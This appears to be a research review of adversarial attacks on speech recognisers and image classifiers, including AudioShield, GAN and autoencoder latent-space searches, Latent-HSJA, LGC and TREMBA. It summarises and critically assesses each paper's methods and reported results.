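The limit applies to the code, so the new waveform may differ greatly from the original. In that sense, the results are unrestricted adversarial examples. VITS was trained partly with a discriminator, but AudioShield's training doesn't use one.

Training uses DeepSpeech2 as the surrogate and a target phrase such as "open the door". The program first synthesises the phrase in several voices and encodes each version. It picks one code and scales it down as far as it can while the surrogate still recognises the phrase. The scaled code becomes the starting value of $\delta$. Gradient steps then adjust $\delta$ to reduce the surrogate's CTC loss for the phrase over many recordings, while a second loss keeps $\delta$ similar to the code of the spoken phrase.

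The latent code represents features of speech that many recognisers use, whereas a perturbation of raw samples can exploit details that affect only the surrogate. Jin and colleagues tested part of this explanation by removing the similarity loss. The success rate fell from about 80% to 55% on two commercial services, from 91% to 77% on Google's and from 78% to 74% on Amazon's.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* provides separate evidence that changes to speech features also survive defences. On an undefended Whisper-small, the attack on speech features caused a word error rate of 75%, slightly below the 79% caused by the best repeated-gradient attack on the waveform. On adversarially trained versions, it still caused 67% to 71%, while the waveform attack caused only 30% to 39%.

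### Results on commercial and language-model-based recognisers

Jin and colleagues counted a clip as protected if the transcript's character error rate was at least 50%. For each system, the table compares AudioShield with the best of three earlier universal attacks. Qwen-Audio and MooER are built on large language models.

| Recogniser | AudioShield | Best earlier attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 90.6% | 62.7% |
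| Amazon | 77.8% | 50.3% |
| iFlytek | 80.1% | 74.6% |
| Alibaba | 81.1% | 63.8% |
| Qwen-Audio | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| MooER | 80.0% | 63.6% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 85.4% | 66.5% |

This is strong transfer from a single, much older surrogate, but the comparison overstates AudioShield's advantage. All the targeted attacks used "open the door", which Jin and colleagues chose because it was among AudioShield's best phrases. On iFlytek, AudioShield beat an earlier attack called AdvDDoS by 40 points with this phrase, but by only 10 on average over ten phrases.

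They also left out clips for which a recogniser returned nothing usable, although an empty transcript also protects the speaker. Google failed on about 469 of 2,000 AudioShield clips and about 1,480 clips from the attack by Zong and colleagues. If these counted as protected, both attacks would protect roughly 90% of clips on Google, averaged over the ten phrases, and AudioShield's advantage there would be its better sound quality.

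### Can people still understand it?

On an automatic quality measure that runs from 1 to 5, clean speech scored 3.99, AudioShield 2.45 and the earlier attacks 1.33 to 1.71. Forty-nine listeners gave AudioShield an average of 2.91 and the earlier attacks averages between 1.16 and 1.56, on a scale where 3 meant slight noise and average naturalness.

The survey also asked listeners to write down what they heard, but Jin and colleagues report only the quality ratings. This omission is serious because $\delta$ contains features of a different spoken phrase. If people also mishear the words, the clips are not adversarial examples, and callers would have trouble being understood. The study also lacks a control in which speech passes through VITS without a perturbation, which would show how many errors VITS causes by itself. VITS probably doesn't cause most of them, since larger perturbations protected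 more clips.

In a live test, AudioShield protected eight or nine of ten clips on each commercial service. It added a 409-millisecond delay, which Jin and colleagues consider acceptable but many callers would probably notice. Over Zoom, it protected 80% of clips, and listeners rated the sound 3.61.

### What an eavesdropper could do

Simple filters hardly helped the eavesdropper. AudioShield still protected 75% to 91% of clips, depending on the service, after the audio was smoothed or its sampling rate was temporarily reduced. The same kind of smoothing had stopped most of Occam's clips, but Occam's task was harder because its clips had to keep producing one exact transcript, while AudioShield only needs the transcript to be sufficiently wrong.

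Detecting the protection is easier than removing it. One detector transcribes the first part of a clip separately and compares the result with the transcript of the whole clip. Using the first three quarters, it scored 88% on a measure where guessing gives 50% and perfect detection gives 100%. An eavesdropper with this detector would often know that the caller was hiding the words, but wouldn't recover them.

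Jin and colleagues also ran protected speech through VITS again, with and without smoothing or random noise in the latent code. This made the speech unintelligible to people and left word error rates above 100%. They did not try retraining a recogniser on protected speech, although an eavesdropper with a copy of AudioShield could make as many matching clean and protected recordings as this required. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) considers a similar opponent, who uses such pairs to train a network that removes perturbations hiding a speaker's identity. An eavesdropper can also store calls and try a better recogniser on them years later, because the caller can't update the protection once a call has been recorded.

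### Other uses for privacy

Some systems protect the speaker's voice instead of the words. *VSMask* (2023) predicts perturbations for live speech to interfere with voice cloning. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) adds a perturbation to anonymised speech to make it harder for an attacker to link the speech to the speaker. Most methods of removing the perturbation weakened it but also distorted the speech, which made re-identification less effective. *DUAP* (2026) uses one universal perturbation against both speech recognition and speaker recognition.

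*IO-RAE* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to generate misleading but plausible content that hides the real words from both people and speech recognisers. The process can be reversed if the speaker wants the original back, and the recovered audio scored 4.45 on a standard speech-quality measure, comparable to a high-quality original.

Protection is easier when the eavesdropper's recogniser is a fine-tuned version of a public model. *TransferBreaker* (2026) reports that perturbations made using the public model work almost as well against its private, fine-tuned versions as a white-box attack would.

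## Searching a generative model for inputs that fool a classifier

AdvGAN needs a generator trained specifically to fool a classifier. An attacker can instead search the latent space of a generative model trained on ordinary images.

Images that the classifier mislabels this way are easy to find, but it is harder to know what they depict. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) asked people to label generated digits that fooled a classifier. People recognised most of the digits, but only about half of the supposed 1s. Newer attacks often start from a real photograph and use an autoencoder instead of a GAN. This makes the correct label more certain, though people can often see that the image has been altered.

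### Who decides the correct label

Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's label for an image $x$, and $o(x)$ the label that people give it. Song and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image for which

$$o(x) \neq f(x)$$

Ordinary adversarial examples also satisfy this condition, as does every test photograph that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. A count of such images is therefore not very informative by itself.

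Most attackers avoid asking people for the label $o(x)$ by using a conditional generator, which takes a requested class as well as a latent vector, and assuming that the image shows the requested class. Suppose 1% of the generator's digits don't show the requested class, and the classifier misclassifies 0.5% of the rest. Among 10,000 random images, the classifier will disagree with the requested class on up to 100 faulty digits and about 50 correct ones. Only those 50 are adversarial examples, but a search that rewards disagreement will find both kinds.

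### The first GAN searches

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a GAN and an inverter, a second network that maps an image back to a latent vector. Their search starts from the latent vector of a real image. It tries random vectors around that point, widens the radius until the classifier's label for the generated image changes, and keeps the nearest vector that changed it. The search needs only the classifier's labels, so it also worked on random forests, which have no gradients.

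The search also took a lot of computation. The basic version tries 5,000 vectors each time it widens the radius by 0.01. Against LeNet, a small network for reading digits, it found adversarial examples at an average distance of 1.61, which implies about 800,000 queries per image. A coarse-to-fine version was about four times faster.

Some of the altered images may no longer belong to their original class. To make a classifier call a church a tower, the search sharpened the roof, narrowed the building or turned a tree into a tower. The classifier was only 71.3% accurate on ordinary test photographs. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small latent changes preserve the class. In a pilot study with 20 digits, participants said 71% of the time that the images made against LeNet looked handwritten, but they were not asked which digit they saw.

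Song and colleagues generated images from scratch. For a conditional generator $g$, they searched for a latent vector $z$ that minimises

$$-\log f(t \mid g(z,y)) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\,0) - \lambda_2 \log c(y \mid g(z,y))$$

where $y$ is the requested class and $t$ the wrong class the attacker wants. The first term raises the target model's confidence in $t$. The second keeps the $m$ numbers in $z$ close to a random starting point $z^0$, so that different starts give different images. The third is a partial safeguard against the labelling problem, because it requires a separate classifier $c$, trained along with the GAN, to still recognise the requested class. The search follows the target model's gradients, so this is a white-box attack.

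For each digit, they made 1,000 images to fool each of two classifiers with certified defences, which come with proofs that small perturbations can't change most of the classifier's answers. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled or rejected each image, and the majority decided. On real MNIST digits, this procedure was right 99.6% of the time.

The workers chose the requested digit for 86.6% of the images made against one classifier and 88.8% of those made against the other. For the digit 1, the figures were 48.3% and 57.3%, probably because a single stroke leaves little room for change. The workers chose the requested digit for about 81% of the 7s and for between 86% and 97% of the images of each other digit.

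Song and colleagues also attacked the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. They tried to make the network predict specific wrong classes, and 85.2% of their images both fooled it and passed the human check. The best published perturbation attack had succeeded on 10.4%, but it could change each image only by a limited amount, so the comparison mainly shows that the network's training did not cover images like those Song and colleagues generated. The images that passed the check were less effective against five other classifiers, which still classified 77% to 95% of them correctly.

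### Evolving latent vectors

*Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) uses a genetic algorithm to search a conditional GAN. The attack is score-based and uses no gradients. The target models are a simple network that classifies MNIST digits with over 99% accuracy and a ResNet that classifies CIFAR-10 objects with 94.4% accuracy. A particle swarm can replace the genetic algorithm, and can also search the latent space of a generator that outputs perturbations.

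The search for images of one class runs as follows.

1. The program draws 50 random latent vectors of 100 numbers each for digits, or 100 vectors of 80 numbers for objects.
2. The generator turns each vector into an image of the requested class, and the target model returns its class probabilities.
3. The program computes each vector's fitness from those probabilities.
4. To choose a parent, it picks three vectors at random and takes the fittest.
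5. It makes new vectors by exchanging the stretch between two random positions in a pair of parents, then adding random noise to some of the numbers.
6. The best of the old and new vectors survive, and the program returns to step 2, for 400 generations in all.

Nesmachnow and Toutouh compare two fitness functions. Let $k$ be the requested class, $c_k$ the target model's probability for it, and $c_{(1)}$ and $c_{(2)}$ the highest and second-highest probabilities of any class. Then

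$$f_1 = 1 - c_{(1)} \qquad\qquad f_2 = 1 - (c_{(1)} - c_{(2)}) + 1 - c_k$$

The first rewards low confidence in every class. The second rewards nearly equal probabilities for the two most likely classes and a low probability for the requested one. Suppose the attacker requests a 3 and the classifier has only three digits to choose from.

| Image | 3 | 8 | 9 | Classifier's answer | $f_1$ | $f_2$ |
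| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 9 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 9 | 0.50 | 1.92 |

$f_1$ is highest for image B, which the classifier gets right, while $f_2$ is highest for image D, which it gets wrong. This is probably why the search found more attacks with $f_2$. Both functions give image C, the confident mistake, a lower score than image B, so neither directly rewards the errors that would matter most in practice.

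Nesmachnow and Toutouh ran the search 30 times for each class. They also tested a local search that changes one vector at a time and restarts when it stops improving. The table shows the share of all generated images that the classifier got wrong.

| Target model | Genetic, $f_1$ | Genetic, $f_2$ | Local search, $f_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 24% | 35% | 27% |
| Objects | 58% | 75% | 55% |

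The total is 1.5 million images per fitness function for digits and, based on the published percentages, about 4 million for objects. Error rates varied greatly between classes. If each digit accounts for a tenth of the images, the classifier got 72% of the 3s wrong with $f_2$ but only 1% of the 9s.

### What the 35% and 75% measure

Nesmachnow and Toutouh's definition of an attack includes images that the classifier labels correctly but with two classes almost tied. Their headline rates of 24% and 35% exclude these images. The breakdown for the digit 3 lists 58,512 attacks with $f_1$, all with wrong labels, and the 24% is calculated using the same number. Adding the correctly labelled digits whose top two probabilities were less than 0.1 apart would raise the rates to 28% and 37%.

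These rates count images, whereas attack success rates usually count attempted attacks. The 35% is the share of misclassified images among all those the genetic algorithm produced, including the ones from before its first success. The program continues after that success, and every further misclassified image counts towards the rate. A search that found one good vector early and spent the rest of the run making variations on it would therefore score very well.

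This probably happened often, because children inherit most of their numbers from their parents, and on objects the average fitness stopped rising after about 50 of the 400 generations. The 523,273 attacks on digits with $f_2$ come from only 300 runs, and Nesmachnow and Toutouh don't report how many runs succeeded or how different the images within a run were. The same problem affects the comparison with the local search, which may find fewer misclassified images partly because it restarts in new places. They also give no figure for random latent vectors, which would show how many errors occur without a search.

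The classifier made many of its errors with low confidence. It gave a wrong class a probability above 0.5 in only 27% of the 305,578 attacks on aeroplanes with $f_1$. With $f_2$, it did so in 74% of attacks, and in 29% it gave a wrong class a probability above 0.9.

The largest uncertainty is what the images show. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could correctly classify all the generated images, but they don't report having people label them. If people rejected as many digits as in Song and colleagues' study, the 35% figure would fall to 30% or 31%.

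The true loss could be larger, because neither fitness function includes a second classifier to check the requested class. Both also reward images on which the classifier is undecided, and these are likely to include badly formed digits. Nothing keeps the latent vectors close to those used in the generator's training, so repeated mutation may move them into regions where the generator works poorly. The 75% figure is even more doubtful. Song and colleagues chose not to use CIFAR-10 because they expected people to find its labels more ambiguous than those of digits.

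### Latent-HSJA: searching with labels only

A genetic algorithm like this one needs the classifier's probabilities, whereas a decision-based attack needs only the predicted label. In *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, Na, Ji and Kim (2022) adapted one decision-based attack, HopSkipJumpAttack, to search the latent space of StyleGAN2, a GAN that produces detailed faces, instead of pixel space. They call the adapted attack Latent-HSJA.

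The attacker has a photograph of the source, the person who should remain recognisable, and one of the target, the person whose name the classifier should return. An encoder network turns both photographs into latent codes $w_{src}$ and $w_{trg}$ of 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers. The attack then looks for a code $w$ that solves

$$\text{minimise } \|w - w_{src}\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(G(w)) = y_{trg}$$

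where $F$ is the classifier, $G$ the generator and $y_{trg}$ the target's name. It starts at $w_{trg}$, where the classifier already gives that name, and uses a binary search to find a point near the source where the answer is about to change. There it tries many small random changes. The changes that keep the target's name show roughly which way to move, and the attack takes a step in that direction and repeats the binary search.

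The main test used 100 randomly chosen images and a classifier trained to recognise 307 celebrities. As with Occam, the attack is guaranteed to succeed, so the useful measure is how closely the result resembles the source image. The table reports a similarity score designed for faces, where higher is better, and LPIPS, an automatic measure of visible difference, where lower is better.

| Queries | Similarity, pixels | Similarity, latent | LPIPS, pixels | LPIPS, latent |
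| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.569 | 0.719 | 0.287 | 0.119 |
| 5,000 | 0.728 | 0.797 | 0.132 | 0.061 |
| 20,000 | 0.895 | 0.819 | 0.029 | 0.049 |

The latent search does better than the pixel search with few queries but worse with many. However, Na and colleagues measure the latent results against the generator's reconstruction of the source, $G(w_{src})$, rather than the photograph. Reconstructions lose detail and can alter a face slightly, so the latent attack's distance from the photograph is larger than the reported figures.

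The labelling problem is different here because the search moves from one person's code towards another's, and a face partway along may really look like both people. Na and colleagues report no study in which people identified the faces, and they observed that the images sometimes did not look right even when the two codes were close.

They also ran the attack five times on Clarifai's commercial celebrity recogniser, which can recognise more than 10,000 people, with the company's permission. After about 20,000 queries, which would cost about $20 at the price they quote, the average similarity was 0.694, lower than the attack on their own classifier reached after 1,000 queries.

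### Stable Diffusion's autoencoder

A face GAN produces only faces. Diffusion models trained on large, varied image collections cover far more subjects. Many of them include an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image into a latent code and a decoder rebuilds the image from that code. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, runs its diffusion process on these codes.

The Latent Transfer Attack, which Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) present in *Latent Transfer Attack*, uses only the autoencoder and never runs the diffusion process. It follows a surrogate model's gradients and sends no queries to the target. The attack is untargeted. It encodes a photograph $x$, then adjusts the code $z$ to minimise

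$$-\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\ell(f(t(x')),\,y)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(|x'_i - x_i| - \epsilon,\,0), \qquad x' = \text{Dec}(z)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss of the surrogate $f$ for the correct class $y$, Dec is the decoder, and $t$ randomly resizes and crops the decoded image. The second term penalises any of the $n$ pixel values that changes by more than $\epsilon$, which is 16 on the 0-to-255 scale.

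The program takes 150 steps. In each step, it decodes the code, averages the loss over four random resizings, and passes the gradient back through the decoder to $z$. After every ten steps, it slightly blurs the change to the code. The decoder turns changes in the code into broad, smooth patterns, which Shaar and colleagues argue transfer better than the fine noise that pixel attacks produce.

They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their published averages include the surrogate, on which most attacks succeed almost every time. The table excludes it and shows average success on eight other models, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The last column comes from a small study in which eight people judged whether single images were original or modified.

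| Attack | Four convolutional models | Four transformers | Judged original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GI-FGSM | 62.9% | 29.6% | 19.2% |
| P2FA | 94.5% | 68.1% | 11.5% |
| BFA | 91.6% | 72.8% | not tested |
| DiffAttack | 50.0% | 41.9% | 57.0% |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 90.9% | 86.5% | 19.0% |

The latent attack was clearly the best against transformers, but P2FA, which works on pixels, did better against convolutional models. People judged 91.5% of unaltered photographs to be original, but they usually noticed the latent attack's changes. DiffAttack, which makes its changes in the latent space of a diffusion model, produced images that were much harder to spot but transferred poorly to other models.

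The comparison also lets the latent attack make larger pixel changes, because exceeding its limit only incurs a penalty. Shaar and colleagues report an average peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how closely two images match, of 22.26 dB. An image in which every value changed by the full 16 steps would score 24.05 dB, and smaller changes would score higher, so at least some of the images must exceed the limit. Encoding and decoding a photograph without attacking it gave 25.98 dB, so part of the distortion does not come from the attack.

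Against five defences, the attack succeeded on an average of 70.8% of images, compared with 47.9% for the best rival. Against a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean the image, it succeeded on 63.9%, and the best rival on 35.5%. Smooth changes are probably harder to remove than fine noise, but larger changes are harder to remove too, and this test doesn't separate the two effects.

*Latent Danger Zone* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents JAD, which replaces the search with a trained latent diffusion model. The model learns from examples produced by white-box attacks on two surrogate networks, a convolutional network and a transformer, and from maps of the image regions that matter most to each. JAD uses the surrogates' gradients to prepare its training data, but needs no surrogate when it alters a new image.

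### Adding the latent change to the original photograph

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, avoid most of the reconstruction error with a simple correction. Their attack, LGC, needs only labels, like Latent-HSJA. It uses a plain autoencoder trained on ImageNet, not one from a diffusion model. If $z_s$ is the code of the original photograph $x_0$, the altered image is

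$$x' = x_0 + G(z) - G(z_s)$$

where $G$ is the decoder. Suppose a pixel is 0.80 in the photograph, 0.74 in its reconstruction and 0.76 after a change to the code. Latent-HSJA would output 0.76, and most of the difference from the photograph would be reconstruction error. LGC adds only the change of 0.02, and outputs 0.82.

The search starts from a code close to where the label changes. It estimates a direction from the labels of small random variations, much as Latent-HSJA does, then follows a semicircle from the current code to $z_s$. No point on this semicircle is further from $z_s$ than the current code, so the change to the code can't grow from one round to the next. The search finds the point on the semicircle where the label changes and repeats the process from there.

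Khine and colleagues took this search from CGBA, an earlier attack that works on pixels. The table compares average L2 distances on ImageNet after 10,000 queries. CGBA-H is a version of CGBA intended for targeted attacks, and ViT is a transformer.

| Attack | ResNet-50, untargeted | ResNet-50, targeted | ViT, untargeted | ViT, targeted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 4.66 | 21.63 | 4.61 | 10.72 |
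| CGBA | 9.45 | 77.88 | 1.71 | 13.71 |
| CGBA-H | 10.21 | 50.43 | 1.83 | 12.85 |
| LGC | 2.38 | 12.85 | 3.10 | 6.34 |

LGC's distance of 12.85 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Khine and colleagues report a sixfold reduction in targeted attacks on ResNet-50, but that is relative to CGBA, the weakest of the other methods on that task. The reduction relative to HopSkipJumpAttack is 41%. In untargeted attacks on ViT, searching pixels produced smaller changes than LGC did. On an adversarially trained ViT, LGC's targeted attacks needed an average distance of 17.13, nearly three times that for the ordinary ViT, while CGBA-H needed 24.61.

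Khine and colleagues credit part of the improvement to a search space with twice as many dimensions as the latent space. Their proof gives this number as an upper limit for the differences between any two decoded images. But in an attack on one photograph, $G(z_s)$ is fixed, so the search has no more dimensions than the latent space. The improvement over other latent attacks more likely comes from keeping the original photograph's detail.

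Khine and colleagues also report a similarity of 0.9999 on faces, compared with 0.811 for Latent-HSJA. These numbers may measure different things, because Khine and colleagues describe their measure as structural similarity, while the 0.811 matches a figure in Na and colleagues' paper that comes from a score designed for faces.

LGC's targeted attacks may not be purely label-only. They start from the code of a photograph of the target class, and if the decoded image isn't classified as that class, LGC adjusts the code with up to 50 gradient steps on a classification loss. Khine and colleagues don't specify which model the gradients come from. If it is a surrogate, the attacker needs that model as well as the queries, and if it is the target model, those attacks are partly white-box.

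## A particle swarm steering a trained generator

AdvGAN's generator makes only one perturbation per image, so the attacker has nothing else to try if it fails. AdversarialPSO can keep trying, but it has to search thousands of coordinates. *Optimizing Latent Variables in Integrating Transfer and Query Based Attack Framework* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches by training a generator in advance, then using a particle swarm to adjust its 50 input numbers.

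They report clear gains over both transfer attacks and evolutionary searches with only 500 queries. The gains probably come more from the generator than from the swarm. The best evidence for this is TREMBA, an older attack that searches a similar generator without a swarm (Huang and Zhang, 2019, *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*).

### The two stages

In the first stage, the attacker trains a generator to output perturbations that fool a surrogate model. Part of the generator's input is a latent vector of 50 numbers, and changing this vector changes the perturbation. In the second stage, the generator stays fixed and each particle is one latent vector $z$. The swarm looks for

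$$\max_{z \in \mathbb{R}^{50}} \; \text{fitness}\big(x + \delta(z)\big)$$

where $x$ is the original image and $\delta(z)$ is the perturbation that the generator makes from $z$. The fitness would normally come from the target model's confidence scores. The generator outputs only a perturbation, so the photograph keeps its correct label, unlike the whole images that Nesmachnow and Toutouh generate.

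ImageNet classifiers typically take 224 × 224-pixel colour images, which have 150,528 coordinates. Searching a latent space of 50 numbers instead cuts the number of coordinates by a factor of about 3,000. Estimating one full gradient by finite differences, as ZOO does, would take 301,056 queries in pixel space and 100 in the latent space. With 25 particles, 500 queries allow 20 rounds, which may be plenty for searching 50 coordinates but is very few for 150,528.

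### What the swarm gives up

For a given photograph, the swarm can find only perturbations that the generator can produce from a latent vector. If none of them fools the target model, more queries won't help, though a search over pixels might still succeed.

How much this restriction weakens the attack depends on what the generator has learned. If the generator only mixed 50 random patterns in the amounts given by the latent vector, the best small perturbation it could make would typically raise the target model's loss by $\sqrt{50/150{,}528}$, or 1.8%, of the increase from the best unrestricted perturbation of the same L2 length. The mixture would have to be about 55 times as long to have the same effect. Searching over 50 numbers is therefore useful only if the generator's patterns are far better than random, which requires the target model to share many of the surrogate's weaknesses.

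The generator may also produce nearly the same perturbation for every latent vector if its training loss rewards only fooling the surrogate. The swarm then has almost nothing to search. Similarly, LTP's generator adds almost the same circular pattern to every photograph.

### What 500 queries achieved

Li and colleagues entered their attack in the Humies Awards, a competition for work that uses evolutionary computation. They reported that, with 500 queries, it did about 20% better than transfer attacks and about 30% better than evolutionary attacks that query the target model.

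The entry doesn't specify whether these are percentage points. If a transfer attack succeeded on 60% of images, a gain of 20 percentage points would raise the rate to 80%, but a relative gain of 20% would raise it to only 72%. The entry also doesn't name the target models or the competing attacks, so it's hard to tell from its figures how the attack would compare with others.

Both comparisons probably favour the combined attack. Transfer attacks send no queries, so they can't correct a perturbation that fails. Evolutionary attacks on pixels usually start without a surrogate and need more queries on large photographs. AdversarialPSO, for example, averaged 2,833 queries on ImageNet. If the rival searches were also limited to 500 queries, many would have stopped before making much progress.

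TREMBA combined transfer attacks and query attacks in 2019, so Li and colleagues are wrong to describe their framework as the first to do so. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes TREMBA as a combination of the two.

They also adapted the generator's output for few-pixel attacks, which change only a handful of pixels but may change them a lot. In the abstract, they present this as evidence of flexibility but give no success rate. Few-pixel attacks would be a useful test of the generator, because here the latent vector saves few dimensions or none. A pixel's position and colour take five numbers, so ten pixels take 50, as many as the latent vector. An attacker can also search those numbers directly, as the One Pixel Attack does with differential evolution (cited in Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*). If a generator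 beat such a search on ten pixels, its advantage would have to come from what it had learned from the surrogate.

### TREMBA

TREMBA's generator consists of an encoder $E$, which compresses a photograph into a short code called an embedding, and a decoder $D$, which turns the embedding into a perturbation:

$$z = E(x), \qquad \delta = \epsilon \tanh(D(z))$$

The output of the tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so no coordinate can change by more than $\epsilon$. Huang and Zhang train both parts against surrogate models with the Carlini-Wagner penalty. They require the wrong class's score to exceed the correct class's by a large margin, because such perturbations transfer better to other models. For a 224 × 224 photograph, the embedding has 1,568 numbers, and the image has 96 times as many.

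The attack on a new model starts from the photograph's embedding. If the resulting perturbation fails, the program improves the embedding with a natural evolution strategy (NES), which estimates a gradient from random samples.

1. It draws 20 random vectors $\nu_1, \dots, \nu_{20}$ from a normal distribution centred on the current embedding $z$, with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. It decodes each vector into a perturbation, adds this to the photograph, queries the target model and computes the penalty $\mathcal{L}(\nu_k)$.
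3. It updates the embedding and returns to step 1.

The update is

$$z \leftarrow z - \frac{\eta}{b\,\sigma^2} \sum_{k=1}^{b} \mathcal{L}(\nu_k)\,(\nu_k - z)$$

where $b$ is the number of samples and $\eta$ sets the step size. Take one coordinate at 0, with $\sigma = 1$ and two samples. The sample at 0.5 has a penalty of 2, and the one at −0.5 has a penalty of 4. The average of penalty times displacement is (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5, so the coordinate rises by $0.5\eta$, towards the better sample. NES then discards the samples, whereas a particle swarm remembers its best positions.

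In the main test, Huang and Zhang trained the generator on 49,000 ImageNet photographs against four surrogates at once: VGG16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet. They then attacked four other networks on a separate set of 1,000 photographs, leaving out any that the network under attack already misclassified. No pixel value could change by more than about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and each attack could use up to 50,000 queries.

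The table shows the average number of queries needed to make each network classify an image as "tench", a kind of fish. Success rates ranged from 92% to 99%. Trans-P-RGF is a pixel search guided by the surrogates' gradients.

| Attack | VGG19 | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NES on pixels | 12,283 | 14,418 | 12,538 | 10,276 |
| NES on pixels, from a transferred example | 6,854 | 8,737 | 8,627 | 9,375 |
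| Trans-P-RGF | 2,262 | 6,309 | 7,263 | 10,048 |
| TREMBA | 853 | 1,206 | 1,124 | 1,210 |

The average query counts for TREMBA leave out its failures, while those for the other attacks include a penalty for succeeding less often. Removing the penalty makes little difference. NES run on pixels, starting from a transferred example, would still need about seven times as many queries as TREMBA.

Untargeted attacks were much easier. TREMBA succeeded on every image and averaged 61 to 183 queries, while NES on pixels averaged 872 to 1,255. So TREMBA already averaged well under 500 queries on ImageNet in 2019, at least for untargeted attacks on these networks.

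Two of the surrogates are smaller relatives of VGG19 and ResNet-34, which may have helped TREMBA attack those two models. But its advantage was just as large on DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2, which are less closely related to the surrogates. All four targets are convolutional networks, however, and perturbations from generators trained on such networks often transfer poorly to transformers. Like AdvGAN, TREMBA also needs a separate generator for each wrong class in a targeted attack.

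TREMBA was weaker against adversarially trained networks, even though its surrogates were also adversarially trained. With a limit of 50,000 queries, it succeeded on 42.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 49.6% of ImageNet images, compared with 33.7% and 38.8% for the best competing attack.

On MNIST, TREMBA succeeded slightly less often than NES, possibly because it could search only the generator's outputs. Against one small network, TREMBA succeeded on 98.0% of digits, while NES, searching over pixels from a transferred example, succeeded on 98.7%. Against another, TREMBA reached 99.75% and NES 99.99%. TREMBA needed far fewer queries in both cases, so an attacker would usually accept the slightly lower success rate.

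### Does the gain come from the swarm?

Huang and Zhang's table separates the effect of the generator from that of the search fairly well, because three of the four attacks use NES. The attack in the second row and TREMBA also learn from the same surrogates. Both get a good starting point this way, but the second-row attack then searches all the pixels, while TREMBA searches a good space that it has learned. The sevenfold saving therefore comes mostly from the learned space.

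Having fewer dimensions does not explain the saving. AutoZOOM also searches the embedding of an autoencoder, but one trained only to reconstruct images, not to fool a surrogate. AutoZOOM succeeded in 26% to 32% of the targeted attacks. When Huang and Zhang shrank its embedding to 512 numbers, its success rate in untargeted attacks fell from about 95% to between 64% and 72%, and its average number of queries rose at least threefold. The redesigned autoencoder may have been worse in other ways, but this result makes it unlikely that Li and colleagues' reduction to 50 numbers would help much without a well-trained generator.

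Sometimes the generator's first perturbation succeeds without any search. With a looser limit of 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, TREMBA's untargeted attacks on VGG19 and MobileNetV2 averaged eight queries. Since one round of NES takes at least 20 queries, at least 60% of these attacks must have succeeded with the first perturbation. In a small test on Google Cloud Vision, TREMBA changed the top label of nine out of ten images with an average of eight queries, so at least six of the nine needed no search.

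PSO may still be useful, because TREMBA doesn't use it and so none of this rules it out. The most informative ablation would keep Li and colleagues' generator and the 500-query budget, but replace the swarm with random latent vectors. Random sampling may be a strong baseline. If one latent vector in 200 fools the target model on a given photograph, 500 random draws would include at least one such vector 92% of the time. Random search also performed nearly as well as a swarm in the test of infrared patches.

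Replacing the swarm with NES, the search TREMBA uses, would show whether PSO searches better. To measure the generator's contribution, one could keep the swarm and replace the generator with a decoder that also takes 50 numbers but was trained only to reconstruct images. Each version should have the same query budget, and should be run several times because both searches are random. Dong and colleagues describe comparing methods at a fixed query budget, and also comparing how many queries each method needs to reach a given success rate.

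The swarm's share of the gain will be unknown until someone publishes such a test, but it is probably small. In the attacks on speaker recognition, estimating a gradient from scores worked better than PSO, and gradient estimation should work well in a smooth space of 50 numbers. PSO may have an advantage if the fitness has many separate peaks, since its particles can explore several at once.

### Other generators and other searches

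Li and colleagues point out that an attacker can replace any component of their framework. Researchers had already tried several alternatives to TREMBA's components.

TREMBA draws its search samples from a normal distribution around the current embedding. CG-Attack, from *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (2020), instead draws them using a normalising flow, an invertible network that turns simple random noise into samples from a more complicated distribution. The flow learns from surrogate models which perturbations are likely to work on a given image. During the attack, the program keeps some of the flow's learned parameters fixed and updates the others using the target model's outputs.

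*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) explains that AdvFlow also combines a pretrained flow with NES. A flow is invertible, so its latent space has as many dimensions as its output. It can save queries by making good samples more likely, but it doesn't reduce the number of dimensions by itself.

DifAttack is closer to TREMBA. Its autoencoder learns from pairs of clean and adversarial images to separate the features that fool a model from those that determine how the image looks. The search then changes only the features that fool the model, which should leave more of the allowed perturbation for that purpose.

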